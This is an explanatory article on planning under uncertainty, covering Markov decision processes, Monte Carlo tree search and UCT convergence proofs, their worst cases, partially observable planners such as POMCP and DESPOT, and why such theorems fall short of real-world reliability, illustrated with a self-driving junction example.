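# Planning under uncertainty: what is proved, what must be tested, and how deployed systems perform

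## What does a guarantee about planning under uncertainty promise?

Planning under uncertainty is the problem of choosing what to do when the results depend partly on chance, or on facts that the decision-maker cannot see. A driver crossing traffic, a doctor choosing a dose and a fund selling a large holding all face it. Search-based planners are computer programs that simulate many possible futures in a model of the world and pick the action with the best average result. Researchers have proved theorems about some of these programs, for instance that the chosen action approaches the best one as the search runs longer. Every such theorem rests on assumptions, and engineers and testers have to check whether a particular car or hospital system meets them.

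### Decisions, policies and values

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated decisions. *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes* (Feldman and Domshlak, 2012) defines an MDP by four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

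A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value at a state is the total reward to expect, on average, from following the policy from there. Where decisions go on without a fixed end, Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, which keeps the sum finite:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

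Here π is the policy, s the starting state, s_t and a_t the state and action t steps later, R the reward, and E the average over random outcomes when actions follow π. An optimal policy has the highest value from every starting state. Planners mostly work with a quantity related to V, written Q(s, a), which is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The best action is the one with the largest exact Q-value, so the difficulty of planning lies in estimating these values.

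Take a car that stands at a junction while another car approaches on the main road. The first car may go or wait. Going earns 1 if the other car yields and costs 1,000 if it does not; waiting earns 0. (The numbers are invented.) Write p for the chance that the other car does not yield. The value of going is then

$$(1-p)\times 1 - p \times 1000 = 1 - 1001p,$$

which is greater than 0, the value of waiting, only when p is below 1/1001. The break-even chance of not yielding is therefore 1 in 1,001, a little under a tenth of one percent. Below it the optimal policy is to go, and above it to wait.

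A self-driving car can measure another car's speed and distance, but it has to infer whether the driver means to yield. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this kind of problem. The planner can't observe the state directly, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible states, and updates it with each observation. POMDPs are much harder to solve than problems in which the planner observes the state. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2008) describes solving them as often intractable except for small problems, and focuses on methods that look ahead afresh at each step. Looking ahead helps because the beliefs reachable from the current one are typically few compared with all possible beliefs, as the chapter *Online Belief State Planning* explains in the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022).

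The planning model consists of the states, probabilities and rewards inside the computer. It can be a written table or just a simulator that takes a state and an action and draws a next state and a reward. Another chapter of the same textbook, *Policy Validation*, describes the policies that its methods produce as optimal "with respect to a model", and that qualification applies to every theorem about planning.

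### How the search works

The direct way to find the best action is to follow every action into every possible next state, and to repeat this down to some depth. In a toy problem from the chapter *Online Planning*, with three states and two actions, each step multiplies the number of branches by six, so a tree ten steps deep has about 60 million paths. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) avoids building the full tree by sampling possible futures, mostly along the branches that look promising so far.

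*Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) describes the four steps in each iteration, or pass, of the search. In selection, the program starts from the current situation and moves down the tree, choosing an action at each state by a fixed formula, until it reaches the edge. In expansion, it adds a new node there. In simulation, it estimates how good the new node is, often by playing on to a set depth with a crude policy such as random moves, though many recent systems use a neural network instead. In backup, also called backpropagation, it carries the result back up the path, adding one to each action's visit count and updating that action's average reward. The planner repeats these steps until time runs out, then takes one real action, observes the new situation and begins again.

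The selection formula matters most for the theory. The standard one, UCT, comes from a 2006 paper by Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. They treated each state in the tree as a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown payouts, a well-studied puzzle called the multi-armed bandit, and borrowed a rule from it. In state s, the search picks the action a with the largest

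$$Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here Q(s, a) is the average reward so far from iterations that took action a in state s, and it estimates the true Q-value. N(s) counts the visits to s, N(s, a) counts how many of those chose a, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant C sets the weight on exploration; Pozanco and colleagues give √2 as the typical choice when rewards lie between 0 and 1. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, labels the two terms "win rate" and "newness". The second term is large for an action that the search has rarely tried, and it grows whenever the search tries a different action in s, so the search never permanently abandons any action.

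*Online Planning* illustrates the effect with the game 2048, in which a player slides numbered tiles in one of four directions and a new tile then appears at random. C is 100. After one trial each, the averages are 72 for left, 44 for down, 36 for right and 88 for up. The bonuses are equal, so the search tries up again, but this time the result is only 44 and the average for up falls to 66. If we apply the formula once more, left has the highest score, about 199, and is tried next. Even right, which has the lowest average, scores about 163 against 156 for up, because up has been tried twice and so has a smaller bonus.

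The formula governs only which actions the search explores. A separate rule chooses the action to take once the search ends, and this rule varies between programs. Kocsis and Szepesvári return the action with the highest average reward, while Feldman and Domshlak observe that other programs take the most visited action or use some randomised rule. A theorem about one of these variants does not automatically apply to another.

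### Kinds of guarantee

The weakest kind of guarantee, and the most often cited, is convergence in the limit. Kocsis and Szepesvári claimed in 2006 that the probability of choosing a wrong action at the root of the search tree goes to zero as iterations increase without bound. Shah and colleagues later found the proof incomplete, because one step assumes that samples are independent, and in the search they are not. They proved convergence for a version with a different exploration bonus. The search may well converge with the standard bonus too, but the 2006 argument does not prove it. According to the review of earlier work in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), Cömer and colleagues extended the repaired proof to random transitions, the case that matters under uncertainty, only in 2025.

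A finite-time guarantee bounds the error after n iterations, which convergence alone does not. Shah and colleagues' bound on the error in the estimated value has two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The second is a fixed fraction of the initial error of the leaf evaluator (the function that estimates value where the search stops), so more iterations don't reduce it.

Other theorems bound regret, the reward lost by not having taken the best action, and these are easy to misread because the word has two meanings. Cumulative regret adds up the losses from every trial made along the way. That is the right measure for a gambler, who pays for each bad pull of the lever. A planner pays nothing for a crash inside its own simulator; the rewards collected there are, in the word Feldman and Domshlak use, "fictitious". What counts for it is simple regret, the expected loss from the one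 action it finally takes:

$$\Delta(s,a) = Q(s,a^{*}) - Q(s,a),$$

where a* is the best action and both Q-values are the true ones. The two measures pull against each other to some extent, since a search that keeps its cumulative regret low spends few trials checking that the apparently bad actions really are bad. UCT's formula comes from the theory of cumulative regret. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) accordingly defines a "consistent" planner by the other measure, as one whose expected simple regret goes to zero.

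Simple regret measures the expected loss from a single decision, assuming perfect play afterwards. These losses add up over a whole run, so a small bound on simple regret can still allow a large total loss. For example, a planner with an expected loss of 0.01 at each of a hundred decisions ends up, on average, 1 short of the optimum.

Guarantees about value and regret concern averages, so enough small gains can outweigh a small chance of disaster, as in the junction example. A safety guarantee instead forbids certain states, or caps the probability of reaching them, whatever the reward. Pozanco and colleagues work with the strict version, which forbids states outright. In their running example, an office workflow for approving applications, no application should end up both approved and escalated. They give a planner that forbidden combination as its goal, and it finds a three-step route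 (submit, escalate, approve directly). They then change the actions until no route exists, for instance by allowing direct approval only for clients marked as safe. The forbidden state is then provably unreachable in the workflow as modelled. The actions in that example are deterministic. Where outcomes are random, it is often impossible to rule out a forbidden state entirely, so the constraint becomes a limit on probability, and its reliability depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are.

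### Why none of this is reliability

A guarantee about planning mostly concerns how one action compares with the alternatives inside a model. Reliability, by contrast, is how often the whole system performs without failure in its real operating conditions. Engineers state it as a frequency. For example, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

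A policy with zero regret can still fail to prevent a collision. *Policy Validation* describes a simulated system that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. When little time remains before a possible collision, even the optimal policy, which has zero regret, fails to prevent it because the aircraft cannot change its vertical speed fast enough. Avoiding collisions does not guarantee zero regret either. At the junction, a car that always waits never hits anyone by pulling out, but it has positive regret whenever the chance of not yielding is below the break-even point.

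Rabanser and colleagues make a similar separation for AI agents built on language models. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure each separately from ability. Their consistency score for a task is (2q − 1)², where q is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. The score ranges from 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time to 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails. Across the 15 models they tested, recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. These agents are not search planners, so the figures do not transfer to planners, but the reason for measuring reliability and ability separately still applies.

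"Simulation" can refer to either planning or testing. A planner may run a million iterations before a single manoeuvre, but these are samples from its own model and do not test the planner. A test runs the finished system, preferably in a simulator that its designers did not also use for planning. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that for systems that act step by step, the measurement should cover the entire course of a task as well as its final result. Working out how many test runs are needed to show that failures are rare is a separate statistical problem.

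### Four assumptions between theorem and world

The guarantee first requires enough computation. A limit theorem describes a search that can run forever, but a car at a junction has to decide within moments. If the search stops early, it may not have sampled any future in which the other driver fails to yield. Looking further ahead also takes more computation. In the aircraft problem, *Online Planning* compares planners that look 10, 20 and 40 seconds ahead. The 10-second planner gives no advice until 10 seconds before a possible collision, which compromises safety, and the 20-second planner still misses cases where an earlier warning would reduce the risk.

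The theorems also assume a correct model. The search converges on the best action for its planning model, which at the junction is one number, the chance of not yielding. The best action changes at a chance of 1 in 1,001, so if the true and modelled chances are on opposite sides of that threshold, more search only makes the planner more likely to choose the wrong action.

A proof of optimality applies to the objective as written, so the objective also has to reflect what people want. The aircraft example in *Policy Validation* gives a collision a penalty of 1 and each change of advice a penalty of 0.01. The smaller penalty is there to discourage the system from changing its advice, but the optimisation treats a hundred changes as equal to a collision, which nobody believes. The junction objective has no penalty for waiting, so a car can wait for hours without losing any reward, however long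 the queue behind it.

Last, the software and its surroundings have to behave as specified. The proofs describe an algorithm, but in use that algorithm is code that runs alongside other code, takes input from sensors and controls hardware such as brakes. In 1999 NASA gave control of the Deep Space One spacecraft to Remote Agent, an AI system that combined a planner with a program for carrying out the plans. Despite a year of extensive testing, Remote Agent froze. The plan had no errors, but two processes in the program carrying it out were each waiting for the other. This happened because of a coincidence of timing so unlikely that the tests had missed it. Engineers reactivated the system two days later, and it completed all its objectives.

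## How much search is needed before the chosen action can be trusted?

In 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári claimed that UCT eventually finds the best action, and they gave a bound on its error after a finite number of iterations, which a planner with a deadline needs. According to Chang (2024), in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, the claimed error shrank in proportion to ln n / n, where n is the number of iterations. This expression is about 0.000014 at a million iterations. However, the 2006 proof does not support such a rate, and in bad cases UCT needs more iterations than any computer could perform.

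### The 2006 proof and its repair

In the textbook slot-machine problem, each machine pays out from a fixed distribution and pulls are independent. The average payout therefore approaches the true value quickly as pulls accumulate, and the chance of a large error falls exponentially with the size of the error. UCT's bonus, √(ln t / s) for an action tried s times in t visits, relies on this behaviour.

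Only the bottom layer of a search tree behaves like that. Higher up, the reward from an action depends on which actions the search picks further down, and those choices change as the search goes on. Early iterations through a good action may return poor rewards because the search has not yet found the right continuation. The rewards therefore shift over time, and each depends on earlier ones. The false assumption of independence that Shah and colleagues found is in a lemma used to support the claim that errors settle exponentially fast. The 2006 argument applies that claim layer by layer up the tree, so the proof of its main theorem also fails.

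A better proof of the same intermediate result may not exist. Shah and colleagues cite work from 2009 by Audibert and co-authors, who showed that the standard rule's total loss settles only polynomially even on ordinary slot machines. Under a polynomial law, doubling the size of an error divides its probability by some fixed factor, such as 16, whereas under an exponential law large errors become negligible much sooner. The repair is to use a bonus large enough for the slower law. Leaving out constants, Shah and colleagues use

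$$\frac{t^{1/4}}{\sqrt{s}} \quad \text{in place of} \quad \sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{s}}.$$

For an action tried 100 times in 10,000 visits, the new bonus is 1 and the old one is 0.30. If the action still has only 100 tries after 100 million visits, the new bonus is 10 and the old one is 0.43, so the repaired search returns to neglected actions far more often. Auger, Couëtoux and Teytaud had already proved convergence with a polynomial bonus in *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees with Polynomial Exploration*.

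With the new bonus, the two-part error bound of Shah and colleagues takes this form:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_n(s)\big] - V^{*}(s)\,\right| \;\le\; \gamma^{H}\varepsilon_0 + O\!\left(n^{-1/2}\right).$$

The left side is the gap between the expected estimate after n iterations and the true optimal value of state s. H is the depth of the tree, γ is the discount factor, and ε₀ is the largest error of the leaf evaluator. With γ = 0.95 and a depth of 20, the fixed term is about 36 percent of the evaluator's error. The other term comes from exploration. The search uses roughly √n of its n iterations on inferior actions, and their rewards stay in the average, so this term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many iterations.

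The theorem covers problems with finitely many actions, bounded rewards, one strictly best action and no randomness in the transitions. Chang reports that a later version of the paper outlines an extension to random transitions but does not fully analyze it. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) completes that analysis for fixed transition probabilities. A year earlier, Dam and co-authors proved convergence for a variant that replaces the ordinary average with a power mean, which gives high rewards more weight. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) extends that work to searches that merge identical states reached by different routes, and *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) applies the corrected bonus to problems with hidden states.

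Chang argues that the search also eventually finds the best action with the original bonus, because it keeps trying every action. But the argument doesn't show how quickly this happens, so it doesn't help in deciding when to stop searching.

### A chain that defeats the search

The repaired theorem also leaves open how large the constant in front of 1/√n can be. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2014; first presented in 2007) describes an artificial problem, now called the D-chain, that gives an idea of how large it can get. The planner faces a chain of D decisions, and at each one it can stop and collect a reward, or continue. With D = 25, stopping at the first decision earns 0.96, stopping at the second earns 0.92, and each later stop earns 0.04 less, down to 0 at the last. Continuing all 25 times earns 1. Nothing is random. The right first action is to continue,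 but every reward along that route is below 0.96 except the one at the end.

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, work out how many iterations pass before the search first collects the 1. They begin with a bonus of the same form as the repaired one, t^(1/4)/√s. Write m_d for the number of iterations so far that have continued at least d times. At the decision reached after d − 1 continuations, stopping has an average of exactly 1 − d/D. Continuing has an average of at most 1 − (d + 1)/D, because the search has so far seen only later stops. Continuing is therefore behind by at least 1/D, and the search picks it only if the bonus makes up the difference:

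$$\sqrt{\frac{\sqrt{m_{d-1}}}{m_d}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{D}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{m_{d-1}}{D^4} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{m_d}{D^4}\right)^{2}.$$

Divided by D⁴, the number of iterations squares with each step back towards the start. Ten squarings raise a number to the power 1,024.

Squaring makes a number larger only if it is above 1, so the inequality doesn't help until some count exceeds D⁴, which is 390,625 at depth 25. The original paper overstated the bound for rewards between 0 and 1 because it did not square the divisor along with the count at every level. Orseau and Munos corrected this by first showing that counts near the end of the chain grow large enough. Their closed formula is loose and gives only 2^16 at depth 25, whereas they state 2^1024. The larger figure follows from their full inequality, which includes the bonus for stopping, when it is applied one level at a time. The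 count reaches about 2,100 at 15 continuations, 51,000 at 12 and 1.2 million at 10. The last is about three times D⁴, and ten squarings then raise the total above 2^1024.

That is about 10^308 iterations. A computer running a billion iterations per second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^27. A plain search through every path takes about 2^25, or 34 million. UCT's original logarithmic bonus needs even more iterations than 10^308, because each step back roughly exponentiates the count instead of squaring it.

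AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs, use a different bonus, c·P·√t/(s + 1), where c is a constant and P is the prior, a weight that a neural network gives to each action before the search tries it. Orseau and Munos find doubly exponential growth here too. For a chain of 20 decisions and c = 4, they state a bound of 2^2048 iterations. Even their looser closed formula gives 2^256, or about 10^77, while an exhaustive search needs about a million. They assume a deterministic tree in which the network gives both actions equal weight at every decision, the search values actions by the plain average of their rewards, and the program keeps revisiting finished branches. The bound does not apply to a program that marks such branches as done.

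An algorithm that is misled into stopping at once on this chain earns 0.96 instead of 1. The loss is small because of the rewards chosen for this example. If we halve all the stopping rewards and keep the final reward at 1, the squaring argument still works with 2D in place of D, and the loss rises to 0.52.

Coquelin and Munos attribute the failure to excessive optimism. The average plus the bonus should be an upper limit on an action's true value, but on the D-chain it is not. They propose a safer variant whose bonus grows exponentially with the number of steps remaining. The variant's bound on total regret still contains the factor (1 + √2)^D, which is about 3.7 billion at depth 25. The variant is also slow on easy problems. If one branch held only zeros and the other only ones, it would keep sampling both almost equally for a time that grows exponentially with depth.

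### Sampling every action equally

A planner can avoid the trap by searching all branches equally, however promising they look. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) describes a way to do this with only a simulator. From the current state, the planner runs the simulator C times for each of k actions. It does the same from every resulting state, down to depth H. Then it works back up, averaging over the C samples for each action and taking the highest average as the value of the state.

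The computation required is of order (kC)^H, which does not depend on the number of states, even if that number is infinite. The calculation uses only the average value of the next state, which a hundred samples can estimate fairly well even when they are too few to show which of a million next states are likely. Kearns and colleagues prove that, with C and H large enough, the resulting policy is within a chosen error ε of optimal from every state.

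The search tree grows exponentially with the horizon. With 5 actions, 100 samples of each and 10 steps, it has 500^10 branches, or about 10^27. The theorem's formulas for C and H give much larger values. For 5 actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 (so no policy can be worth more than 10) and an allowed error of 0.1, they give a depth of about 100 and about 9 × 10^12 samples per action at every node, which is too large a search for anyone to run. Kearns and colleagues also show that exponential dependence on the horizon is unavoidable without further assumptions about the problem.

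*Blazing the trails before beating the path* (Grill, Valko and Munos, 2016) compares equal sampling with UCT. Equal sampling has a better worst case but gains nothing when a problem is easy. UCT does well on some problems but can do much worse than equal sampling on others, especially where a narrow good path runs through a branch that otherwise looks poor.

### What a rate leaves out

Chang's note makes the point about constants from the opposite direction, with an algorithm that has a better rate than the repaired UCT and is mostly useless. He treats each complete policy as one slot machine. The policy stays the same every time the search tries it, so its rewards are independent and do not shift, and the standard theory applies even with random transitions. The error is at most of order

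$$\frac{|A|^{|X|H}}{\Delta_{\min}}\cdot\frac{\ln n}{n},$$

where |A| is the number of actions, |X| the number of states, H the number of steps, and Δ_min the difference in value between the best policy and the next best. For large n this beats 1/√n easily. But with two actions, ten states and 15 steps there are 2^150 policies, about 10^45, and the bound applies only once the search has had time to try each of them.

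Chang compares the bounds for a problem of this size with deterministic transitions, where the leading factor falls to 2^15. The repaired UCT has the smaller bound at first, but the bound for the method with the better rate eventually becomes smaller. If we set the unspecified constants to 1, this happens at roughly 480 million iterations. Chang uses his method to argue that existing theory does not explain why UCT works as well as it does; he does not recommend using the method.

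Random transitions further increase the amount of search needed, because the search has to estimate the value of every possible next state. Chang expects the bound to grow by a factor of up to 1/β, where β is the smallest transition probability. Rare next states with very large values are especially difficult because the search must visit them often enough to estimate both their probability and their value.

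The denominator of his bound for the repaired UCT also contains the square of the smallest gap in value between the best action and its rivals. The same gap appears in the proof by Cömer and colleagues and in the constant of a convergence theorem in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026). Cömer and colleagues write that "if we can estimate" the gap, we can set the exploration constants and then calculate how many iterations give a near-optimal answer with a chosen probability. They call this very powerful for safety-critical uses.

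The condition is hard to meet. The gap is a difference between exact Q-values, and anyone who had those would already know the best action. The search's averages can be used to estimate the gap, but how far to trust that estimate depends on the gap itself. The theorems also require the smallest gap anywhere in the tree. If two routes around an obstacle are equally good, that gap is zero and the assumption of a single best action fails.

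At the junction the gap is |1 − 1001p|, where p is the chance that the other car does not yield. The gap is 1.002 when p is 0.002, but only 0.001 when p is 0.001. In Chang's version of the bound, a gap a thousand times smaller requires about 10^12 times as many iterations for the same assurance. An engineer may not care which action the planner takes when a wrong choice would reduce the expected value by only 0.001, but the constants in the theorem still depend on this small gap.

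### A thousand iterations at the junction

Suppose now that the planning model is exactly right and p is 0.002, about twice the break-even chance. Going is worth 1 − 1001 × 0.002 = −1.002 and waiting is worth 0, so the car should wait. The search estimates the value of going from samples, each of which returns either 1 or −1,000. The probability that 1,000 iterations of "go" include no collision at all is

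$$0.998^{1000} \approx 0.135.$$

If none of the simulations includes a collision, the average for going is exactly 1 and the planner chooses to go. This happens in roughly one decision in seven, even with a perfect model and correct code. A single simulated collision would have lowered the average to −0.001, and the car would have waited.

More iterations help, but not steadily:

| Iterations of "go" | Most simulated collisions that still leave a positive average | Probability of wrongly choosing "go" |
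|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.135 |
| 1,100 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 0.005 |

Increasing the number of iterations from 1,000 to 1,100 more than doubles the chance of error. With 1,100 iterations, there are enough successes to outweigh one collision, so the search now chooses the wrong action if it samples either no collisions or one.

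The table counts only iterations that try "go", but UCT also tries waiting, which always returns 0. Because the rewards here span 1,001 instead of 1, the exploration constant that matches the usual √2 is about 1,400. The exploration bonuses then far outweigh the average rewards, so UCT tries the two actions almost equally often for tens of thousands of iterations.

Leaving the constant at √2 causes a different error. Let p be 0.0005, so that going is correct, and suppose the first simulated collision comes on the 50th try. The average for going drops to about −19. With the logarithmic bonus, the search would not try "go" again until the total number of iterations passed about e^9000. With the polynomial bonus and a constant of 1, it would try "go" again after about 330 million iterations, which is far fewer but still too many for a decision made while driving.

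Sampling is unnecessary when the model gives the probability of each outcome, because the planner can calculate the expected value, −1.002, directly. Planners sample when the model can only simulate outcomes, or when there are too many possible outcomes to list.

### Why practice often beats the worst case

UCT has nevertheless worked well on many problems since 2006. One reason is that the lower bounds assume an uninformed search. If the prior in the AlphaZero-style bonus put nearly all its weight on continuing, the search would reach the reward at the end of the 25-step chain within a few dozen iterations. A network trained on similar problems can supply such a prior, but it can be wrong, and a prior that favoured stopping would make the search take even longer to find the reward.

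Real problems also tend to be smoother than the D-chain. Coquelin and Munos define smoothness as a limit on how far the outcomes within a good branch can fall below the best one. When that limit is tight, a few samples are good evidence about the whole branch, and the search can drop bad branches early. On the D-chain, the outcomes beyond the first "continue" range from 0 to 1, so early samples from that branch are misleading. Many driving decisions are probably closer to the smooth case, since braking slightly earlier or later usually gives a similar result unless it causes or prevents a collision.

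Grill and colleagues prove a bound on the number of samples their algorithm, TrailBlazer, needs. If the gaps in value between actions stay above some minimum along all near-optimal policies, that number grows only as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error, which is the same rate as for estimating a simple average. The result holds even with infinitely many possible next states, but an engineer still has to know whether a given problem has such gaps.

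The type of problem matters in games too. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman note in a 2010 abstract, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, that UCT had outperformed minimax search in Go, but that minimax, which assumes best play by both sides, still did better in chess. They attribute such differences to properties of the search space.

Chang speculates that UCT may do well where a few likely states matter most and the unlikely ones have negligible value. If he is right, success in games of that sort is weak evidence that UCT will do well at the junction, where the unlikely state is the collision and its value of −1,000 determines the best action.

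### What to measure at the real time budget

The theorems rarely give a usable number of iterations, so engineers have to measure how the search behaves with the number that the vehicle's hardware can complete within the decision time. These measurements have to include crowded scenes, where each iteration takes longer.

The simplest test is to run the search many times from the same situation with different random seeds and record how often its choice changes. Cömer and colleagues ran a similar test on FrozenLake, a small game in which the player slides unpredictably across a 4 × 4 grid of ice. They measured regret at a square next to the goal, over ten seeds, for different numbers of iterations. Both the average regret and its spread fell as the iterations increased, as their theorem predicts. But ten seeds are too few for a safety decision. If the junction planner errs with probability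 0.135, ten runs will all give the right answer nearly a quarter of the time. A hundred runs would show about 13 or 14 errors.

It also helps to log how many times the search sampled each harmful outcome under the action it chose. At the junction, an average of 1 from 1,000 iterations is weak evidence that the action is safe if none of those iterations contained a collision. Other algorithms are also worth testing at the same budget. Domshlak and Feldman argue in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best fit for a planner that searches afresh before each action.

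Repeated runs of a search can all agree on the wrong action. On the D-chain, every run would choose to stop immediately, and doubling the budget would not change that. Engineers can catch this kind of error only by comparing the search with a method that does not share its weakness. They can use exhaustive search for this on a problem small enough to solve completely, such as the 25-step chain, which has 34 million paths.

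## What can be proved when the planner sees only part of the situation?

So far, the junction example has treated p, the chance that the other driver does not yield, as a known number. A planner that has to infer p starts its search from a belief, which a computer can usually store only approximately. Theorems about such planners have to bound the error in the belief as well as the error in the search.

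### Belief updates and the cost of exact planning

After each action a and observation z, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′. Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016), in *DESPOT*, give it in this form:

$$b'(s') = \eta\, O(s',a,z) \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)$$

T is the probability of moving from state s to s′, O is the probability of observing z in the new state, and η rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1.

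Suppose the car initially believes there is a 0.01 chance that the other driver will not yield. In this invented example, 90 percent of drivers who mean to yield slow down visibly, as do 5 percent of those who do not. If the other car slows, the chance of not yielding falls to 0.0005/0.8915, or about 0.00056, which is below the break-even point of 1 in 1,001. Going is then worth 0.44. If the other car does not slow, the chance rises to about 0.088 and the car should wait. Looking first and going only if the other car slows is worth 0.39 on average, compared with −9.01 for going at once.

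A plan of this kind needs a branch for every possible observation. With 3 actions, 10 observations and 10 steps, the full tree has about 30^10, or 6 × 10^14, beliefs at its deepest level. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning exactly over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete when the state is hidden. It is therefore as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and computer scientists generally believe that no fast algorithm for it exists. When the planner can see the state, the same task takes polynomial time.

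Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 1999 that when a problem has no fixed end, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy's value exceeds a given threshold, even with discounting. Discounting does make approximation possible. With γ = 0.95, rewards more than 90 steps away make up less than one percent of the largest possible total, so a planner can ignore them. It can't ignore distant steps for some goals, such as visiting several places repeatedly forever while avoiding a trap. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *REBA* that finding policies for the general class of such goals is also undecidable, though it becomes decidable for some problems in which observations reveal the state from time to time.

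### Searching over histories

Practical planners use sampling to find approximate solutions. Silver and Veness introduced the best-known one, POMCP, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010). It runs UCT on a tree in which each node is a history of actions and observations. Each iteration draws a starting state from the current belief and simulates forward, so the planner never has to calculate beliefs inside the tree.

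The convergence argument treats each history as the state of a larger MDP. A history contains everything the planner knows, so this larger problem has no hidden state and the guarantee for UCT applies. The argument requires that there are finitely many states, actions and observations, and that starting states are drawn from the true belief. The problems with the UCT guarantee also apply, including the gap in the 2006 proof and the extremely slow worst cases.

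The argument fails when sensors return a continuous reading, such as a distance, as many do. Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*, explain that the chance of simulating the same reading twice is zero. Each history after the first observation therefore contains only one simulated state. The search then plans as if one reading had revealed the true state, and more iterations do not correct this.

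### A fixed set of scenarios

DESPOT, the planner of Ye and colleagues, samples K scenarios before it searches. Each scenario is a starting state and a list of random numbers that determines every later chance event. Each sequence of actions therefore has one outcome per scenario, and the search tree includes only the observations that occur in the scenarios. With 3 actions, 10 steps and 500 scenarios, the tree's deepest level has at most about 30 million nodes.

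A policy can score well on 500 scenarios by luck, particularly if it has many branches that each fit only a few of them. DESPOT therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to the policy's size, |π|, which is the number of decision points in it. This is regularisation, a standard guard against overfitting in machine learning. The policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises the penalised score then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − τ,

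$$V_{\hat\pi} \ge \frac{1-c}{1+c}V_{\pi} - \frac{R_{\max}}{(1+c)(1-\gamma)}\left[\frac{\ln\frac{8}{\tau} + |\pi|\ln(KD|A||Z|)}{cK} + (1-c)\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\tau)}{K}} + \gamma^{D}\right)\right]$$

Here π is any comparison policy, including the optimal one, c is a constant between 0 and 1, D is the depth, and |A| and |Z| are the numbers of actions and observations. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max. The guarantee weakens mainly as the comparison policy gets larger, so the theorem is most useful when a small policy is nearly optimal. The guarantee depends only logarithmically on the number of observations, which must be finite.

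Ye and colleagues tested DESPOT on problems with up to 10^56 states and on a golf cart driving among pedestrians, and they report that 500 scenarios can work well on some large problems. With that many scenarios, however, the theorem may provide no useful guarantee. For example, in a problem with 5 actions, 10 observations, a depth of 90, γ = 0.95, rewards between 0 and 1, and a comparison policy with only 10 decision points, using 500 scenarios and τ = 0.05 makes the right-hand side of the bound negative for every choice of c, so any policy meets it. Limiting the loss in the bound to 2, out of a largest possible value of 20, takes roughly 230,000 scenarios.

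### Planning with weighted particles

A particle filter represents the belief by a weighted sample of states, called particles. After an action, the filter uses the simulator to move every particle to a new state, then multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of the actual observation in that state. At the junction, 1,000 particles might include 10 in which the other driver will not yield. If the other car slows, those 10 each get a weight of 0.05 and the other 990 get 0.9, so the probability that the driver will not yield is 0.00056, the same as Bayes' rule gives. The filter also works with continuous sensors, because it doesn't need a simulated observation to match the actual one exactly. However, the designer must supply a formula for the probability of an observation, whereas POMCP needs only a simulator.

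Lim and colleagues treat the entire weighted sample as the state of a new MDP. Any sampling planner for MDPs, including UCT, can then run on it, though each simulated step costs about C times as much, where C is the number of particles. Their theorem compares the best values in the new problem with those in the original one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by no more than 2λ/(1 − γ), where λ sets the accuracy, if

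$$C = \max\left\{\left(\frac{4V_{\max}d_{\infty}}{\lambda}\right)^{2},\ \frac{64V_{\max}^{2}}{\lambda^{2}}\left(D\ln\frac{24|A|^{\frac{D+1}{D}}V_{\max}^{2}D}{\lambda^{2}} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)\right\}.$$

V_max is the largest possible value. The proof assumes finitely many actions, bounded rewards, a fixed maximum number of steps and a correct observation formula. The theorem's main attraction is that the numbers of states and observations do not appear in it.

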